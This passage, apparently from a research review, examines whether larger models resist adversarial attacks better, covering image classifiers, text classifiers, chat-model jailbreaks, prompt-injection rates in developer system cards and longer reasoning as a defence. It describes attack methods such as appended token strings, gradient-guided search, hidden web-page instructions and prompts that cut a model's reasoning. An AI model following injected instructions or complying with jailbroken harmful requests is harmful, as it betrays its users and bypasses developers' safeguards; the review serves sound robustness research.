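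To estimate how common this is, they took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. The network got 632 of these wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image, then the original, and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 did so for 44%. If people labeled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

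The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. This is lower than the human error rate of about 9.5% because people also mislabelled some images that the rule counts as valid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest were too unclear to recognize. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

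The human figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The three raters were a small sample, and possibly a biased one because they belonged to the team that proposed the explanation. The researchers acknowledge the small number and put part of the data online as a public quiz. Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images, and any mistakes there would lower the figure. The attacks also targeted the network rather than people, so the study does not measure how robust people are, and a different network would have produced different attacked images. The close match between 90.46% and the plateau is therefore suggestive, but it is partly a coincidence that depends on choices made in both calculations.

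Still, the study matters for the claim that vulnerability reflects task difficulty. Difficulty as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard define it depends on the model class, so a more flexible model may overcome it. But if an attack makes an image look like a different animal, no amount of flexibility can recover the original label, because the image no longer shows it. With perturbations of 8/255, this happens to perhaps a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

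That leaves most of the problem unexplained. The raters recognized many of the images that the network misclassified, and the network still scores about 17 points below the estimate for people on the valid images. Larger networks, better data or better training could in principle close that gap. The invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image, produced by the weaker ten-step attack used in training, that people could take for either a dog or a horse. A network trained on such images learns from some wrong labels, and a larger network would only learn those labels more thoroughly.

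### Vision transformers and the current records

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), report that a vision transformer scored higher than the best WideResNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. Earlier transformers trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 had done worse than WideResNets, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on too little data. They trained their transformer with TRADES on the same 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had used.

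| Network | Parameters | Passes through the data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

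A pass here means 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. The paper gives the last score as 74.97% elsewhere.

Moving from ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 made each training step about 3.3 times slower and raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Training ViT-B/2 three times as long added slightly less training time and raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points. The larger network gained another 2.8 points from longer training, so it was still far from using its full capacity after 2,000 passes.

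The training images had a far greater effect than either. ViT-B/2 reached a robust accuracy of 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone. The same network reached 73.77%, about 17 points higher, when trained for the same number of passes on a mixture of 90% generated and 10% original images.

In April 2026, the highest reliable CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was still the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues, compared with 44.04% for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The transformer was not listed, so its 74.97% is the researchers' own measurement. Progress appears to have slowed, since *VanillaBench*'s 2026 survey of the leaderboard found no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues held the record at 42.66%. Their smaller WideResNet-28-10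 reached 38.77%, so size also added about four points on this harder task.

MeanSparse appears to do better on CIFAR-10. It takes the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* ranks it first on that figure. But when attackers replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation while computing gradients, its robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse appears to raise the leading network to 44.78%, but an adapted attack reduces this to 42.25%. Differences of one or two points between leading networks can therefore come from the attack as easily as from size.

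Even the largest robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. The record holder, which has 366 million parameters, labels 93.68% of them correctly. A WideResNet-28-10 a tenth of that size, with standard training, labels 94.78% correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

### When extra size can hurt

Some researchers have found that a larger network can be less robust even after adversarial training. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates ordinary accuracy from perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose predicted label does not change under attack. For a fixed weight on the stability term of the loss (β in TRADES), wider networks had higher ordinary accuracy but lower stability. If stability falls by more than accuracy rises, the wider network has lower robust accuracy. The researchers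 link the lower stability to smoothness and give a theoretical argument that the outputs of wider networks tend to change faster near the training images.

Their remedy is to increase the weight on stability as the network gets wider. Trainers often choose the weight on a small network, where experiments take less compute, and reuse it on a large one, which may make the large network look worse than it needs to. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised this weight, β, from 2 to 6 on ViT-B/2, the attack success rate fell from 25.2% to 24.0%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 5 best for WideResNets. A fair comparison of two networks should therefore tune β for each.

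*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the problem to where the parameters are. A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, and the last has the most filters and most of the parameters. The paper reports that shrinking this stage can improve robustness, and that for a given number of parameters, some distributions of depth and width work better than others. Its remedy is to move capacity out of the last stage instead of enlarging the whole network. RobustBench lists a network of this design at 62.54%, a good score for 2021, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues had reached 62.76% with an unmodified WideResNet-28-10 and a different training procedure.

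Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, prove that extra size can reduce robustness in a simplified model. They study networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. They derive an exact formula for the error under attack on new data when the numbers of inputs, examples and parameters all grow in proportion. After adversarial training, this error can rise when the network has many more parameters than examples. The result suggests keeping size in proportion to the data, much as Bartoldson and colleagues recommend for practical networks. But because their first layer is fixed, these networks cannot learn more robust features, which may be one of the main benefits of extra capacity.

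The two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues fit the pattern that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe, but only slightly. The networks that Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images showed the opposite pattern, with attacks succeeding less often as size increased. Harm from extra size therefore seems to depend on scarce data or unsuitable settings, and is probably avoidable.

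The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues cannot show whether increasing model size N hurts robustness, because its term A/N^α falls as N grows, whatever constants one fits. At most, it can show that larger size stops helping. They also trained their networks on almost every image only once, which left little opportunity to memorize individual images.

### A billion parameters on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 may be too small and too easy to show what very large networks can do. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. To limit the computation, they trained mostly with reduced images and weak attacks, then finished with full-sized images and stronger attacks. On ImageNet, the network exceeded the previous record for robust accuracy against ℓ∞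 attacks by 11.4 points, reaching about 71% at a limit of 4/255.

Bubeck and Sellke conjectured that a robust ImageNet model needs at least 10^10 parameters. The transformer has about a tenth of that number and is far more robust than the networks that existed when they made the estimate, so 10^10 parameters are not necessary for a large practical improvement in robustness. They may still be necessary for near-complete robustness, since the transformer fails on more than a quarter of the images. The law of robustness does not settle which of these meanings of "robust" to use, because it concerns smoothness rather than robust accuracy.

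The different dataset also complicates the comparison. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate is proportional to the number of training images, and they used 14 million, so the estimate for a billion images would be about 70 times higher. But a network trained on each image only a few times may never memorize the label noise, in which case the law would not apply. The result therefore shows that a network can gain a great deal of robustness even if it is smaller than the conjectured size, but it does not contradict the theorem behind the conjecture.

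It also does not show how much of the gain came from size, because the dataset grew enormously too. Separating the two effects would require adversarially training networks of different sizes, some with well over a billion parameters, on one fixed web-scale dataset, with settings tuned for each network. If limited size were the main obstacle, robust accuracy should keep rising strongly as the networks grow. The CIFAR-10 experiments give some reason to expect diminishing gains unless the images also improve.

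## Do larger text classifiers stay ahead of stronger attacks?

Language models span a much wider range of sizes than the image classifiers of Bartoldson and colleagues, so they allow a broader test of whether size improves robustness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models of many sizes into text classifiers and attacked them before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training reliably made the classifiers more robust, but size alone did not. Larger models had some advantages after adversarial training, but at every size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation favored the attacker.

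### Two model families and seven tasks

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers by replacing the last layer with one that chooses between two labels, then training each model on 20,000 labelled examples. Ten of their models come from the Pythia family. These have similar designs and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size. As classifiers, they have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

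The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are newer and more capable, but the comparison is less controlled because Qwen's developers have not published the exact amount of training text for each size, and larger models generated much of that text.

The table describes the six classification tasks and gives the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia models reached without an attack.

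| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million | 11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmlessness | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Passwords | Whether two passwords match | 99.5% | 99.5% |
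| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models write answers to harmful requests, and the attacker tries to make them comply instead of refusing.

Every attack adds a short string of tokens to the text. One attack tries random strings, another uses gradients to improve the string step by step, and the last searches without gradients. The added string is often obvious gibberish, so these changes are not small like a change of 8/255 per pixel in an image. The attacks are still a fair test because the string does not change the correct answer. The design of two tasks guarantees this, and the researchers checked a sample from the other tasks by hand.

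### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On the word-length task, larger models were no more robust.

Ordinary accuracy does not explain why larger models were harder to attack on one task but not another. Accuracy rose by about nine points on film reviews and eight on word length from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, but only the film-review classifiers became harder to attack. Attack success rates cannot be compared between tasks, though, because Howe and colleagues allowed the attack ten search steps on film reviews and spam but only two on word length.

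Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and size had no clear benefit on helpfulness. Robustness varied less with size than it did for Pythia, which the researchers attribute partly to the narrower range of sizes. They suspect that Qwen's huge training set also contributed. Results were similarly inconsistent for Liu and colleagues' search models and Tamber and colleagues' reward models.

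### What a stronger attack costs

Attack success rises much more predictably with the attacker's computation than it falls with model size. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a log₁₀ κ + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If a is 1 and the attack succeeds 1% of the time, ten times the computation raises its success rate to about 9%, and a hundred times raises it to about 50%. A smaller a means that the attacker gains less from extra computation.

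Each search step runs the model, so a larger model takes more compute to attack even if it is no harder to fool. Howe and colleagues therefore divide the compute used in an attack by the compute used in the model's original training, which they estimate as 6 operations per parameter per training token. All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so attacks that use the same fraction of training compute run the same number of search steps.

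Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more search steps to reach the same success rate, and a, which reflects how much extra computation helps the attacker, was usually smaller for these models. But size made little difference to a on the password and word-length tasks under the gradient-guided attack, and on spam, a was larger for larger models under the search without gradients. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps, which suggests that the larger ones take more computation to attack mainly because they take more computation to run.

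### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the gradient-guided attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers usually lose accuracy in adversarial training. The smallest models therefore had enough capacity to resist this attack on these tasks, although standard training had not made them robust to it.

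Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation because each round required more. The researchers describe them as more sample-efficient. However, models of all sizes improved at similar rates, and larger models kept any initial lead without widening it. Larger models may therefore have needed fewer examples because they started out more robust rather than because they learned better from attacks.

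### Attacks that differ from the training attack

Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attacker moved the string. Howe and colleagues trained the models with the string at the end of the text, then tested them with it inserted 90% of the way through. The larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted the string when it came at the beginning, though the researchers ran this test only once per model.

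The model size needed for this kind of transfer seems to depend on the task. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters handled the moved string on spam but not on harmlessness, a much harder task. This fits the idea that harder tasks need more flexible models, but the evidence covers only two tasks.

Larger models gained no special advantage when the search method changed. Models trained against the gradient-guided attack also became more robust to the weaker search without gradients, in proportion to their gains against the gradient-guided one. Training on random strings reduced the gradient-guided attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but did little for large ones. The researchers suspect that the large models had already learned whatever they could have learned from random strings.

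### The balance between offence and defence

Howe and colleagues plot the computation used for adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate on a single input. Each Pythia model has its own curve, and both axes are logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs.

All the slopes are below 1, so for a model of fixed size, the attacker gains an advantage when both sides increase their computation by the same factor. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation multiplies the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by only about 1.4. If the attacker also doubles their computation, their success rate rises above 2%.

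For the same amount of training computation, a larger model takes more computation to attack. The researchers conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

Part of this shift may only reflect the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Suppose a model with ten times as many parameters needs the same number of training rounds as a smaller one, and the attacker needs the same number of search steps. Training compute and attack compute then both rise tenfold. With a slope of 0.5, the larger model's curve is about 3.2 times higher at any given amount of training compute, although the model is no harder to fool. Howe and colleagues also plot both quantities as fractions of the compute used in the original training, which removes this effect for Pythia, so those plots better show whether size itself helps the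 defender.

The forecast has other weaknesses. The largest models had only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest, so their curves are short. The slopes are even less favourable to the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training, and models of every size remained vulnerable when the attack string came first. A more efficient attack would lower every curve, while a way to find training examples with less compute would help the defender. A developer spends compute on training once, while an attacker spends it on every input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who needs only one success would need about 50 inputs on average.

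The attacker's advantage at a fixed model size has therefore been measured for these models and attacks. The prediction that the defender will eventually gain the advantage is much less certain, because it assumes that a trend among models with up to 12 billion parameters will continue at much larger sizes and that attackers will not find better methods.

### Chat models and safety training

Developers train most current language models to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions. This safety training makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently harder to attack on harmful requests, whereas larger classifiers made from the same family were not consistently harder to attack. They think this is because the chat models had safety training and larger models learn more from each example of it. That is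 plausible, but they did not test chat models of the same sizes without safety training.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a smaller benefit in the same family. It compared the chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under a gradient-guided attack and under one that rewrites the request, which takes less computation. Breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest with the gradient-guided attack, but only 2.8 times as much with the rewriting attack. The attack success rate was similar at all three sizes. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each query takes about 14 times as much computation. If the study's figures include that computation, the gradient-guided attack needed only about 1.4 times as many queries to break the largest model as the smallest, and the rewriting attack needed fewer queries for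 the largest than for the smallest.

Zhang and colleagues studied prompts containing mislabelled examples and attribute the rise in robustness across their 21 models to capacity, not to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Models below 70% accuracy on unaltered prompts tolerated almost no wrong labels. But the study's measure of tolerance uses the same 70% threshold, so a model that starts below it cannot score well. Instruction tuning helped small models cross that threshold, so its effect is not fully separate from that of size.

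A test of dedicated safety classifiers also favours larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which judge whether text breaks a given policy, come in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* compared both with the standard gpt-oss models of the same sizes and found that size predicted resistance to attack better than safeguard training did. But Cisco tested whether attackers could make the models produce prohibited content, and safeguard training prepares a model to classify text, so the comparison does not show that size matters more than training against attacks.

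It also has only two sizes, and the gap between them depends on how size is measured. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger standard model and 20.9 billion for the smaller one, but for any one token the larger uses only 5.1 billion and the smaller 3.6 billion. By the number in use, the larger model is only 1.4 times the size of the smaller.

### Evidence from developers' system cards

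Developers publish system cards to report a model's abilities and risks. Many now include tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares four of the company's models without additional safeguards. The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a benchmark that several developers share. The other columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded in each setting when the models could reason before answering.

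| Model | Shared benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so capability is used here as a rough substitute for size. In its Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity skills, and both well below Mythos 5. The more capable models were more robust on the shared benchmark but not in web browsing, where attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5.

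Differences within a single line of models are just as large. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a hijacking rate of 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview, apparently on the same browsing test, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5. The rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Training seems a more likely cause of these changes than size, although outsiders cannot check either.

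Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rank them in opposite orders. On the shared benchmark, Anthropic found that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable model, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. But in OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against Terra (3.32%) or Luna (2.94%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

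One possible explanation is that OpenAI's tests resemble the attacks it used in training, while the shared benchmark contains less familiar ones. That would fit Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models are more robust to a moderately changed attack. But the two tests also use different measures of success, and Anthropic tested its competitor's models through public services that may include extra safeguards.

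### More computation at answer time

A model can also use more computation without having more parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each new token requires another pass through the network, and that pass can use everything written so far. Longer reasoning therefore lets a fixed network carry out a longer calculation, much as extra layers would, so it is another form of flexibility that users can adjust after training.

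Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason for longer. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker demanded a wrong answer, such as 42. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It also reached zero in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks. They say that more computation in pretraining, by contrast, has brought little or no robustness without adversarial training.

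The benefit was much weaker when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers who could rephrase harmful requests found versions that looked acceptable within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels differed little, at 15.6 to 16.8.

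Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to attack. But at most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning off or prompting the model to continue. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Like Zaremba and colleagues, they found no clear gain on harmful requests. They used fixed collections of attacks, so their results do not show how well the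 models would resist an attacker who adapts to longer reasoning.

They also found that longer reasoning is a risk if attackers can read it. If each token has a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal something is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In their tests, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of injected instructions in about 90% of cases at first, but in fewer than 20% as its reasoning grew longer. A case counts as a failure if anything harmful appears in the reasoning, even if the final answer is safe, so the practical danger depends on whether the attacker wants something like a secret password, which only has to appear once.

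In Anthropic's tests, too, reasoning gave no consistent benefit. Turning it on reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues argue that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat robust. They tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, in three versions with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training. An attacker altered an image to make the model repeat an insult written in it, and the researchers told the model to ignore any text in the image. This instruction made the attack much harder against the most robust version, gave no clear benefit to the middle one and did not stop the attack on the least robust one.

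They found the same pattern with longer reasoning. It did little to make a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model more robust at first, but helped much more after they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. They also tested models with 72 and 90 billion parameters and concluded that size did not explain their results. A model has to recognise what is in an attacked image before it can reason correctly about the image, and in these experiments adversarial training provided that ability.
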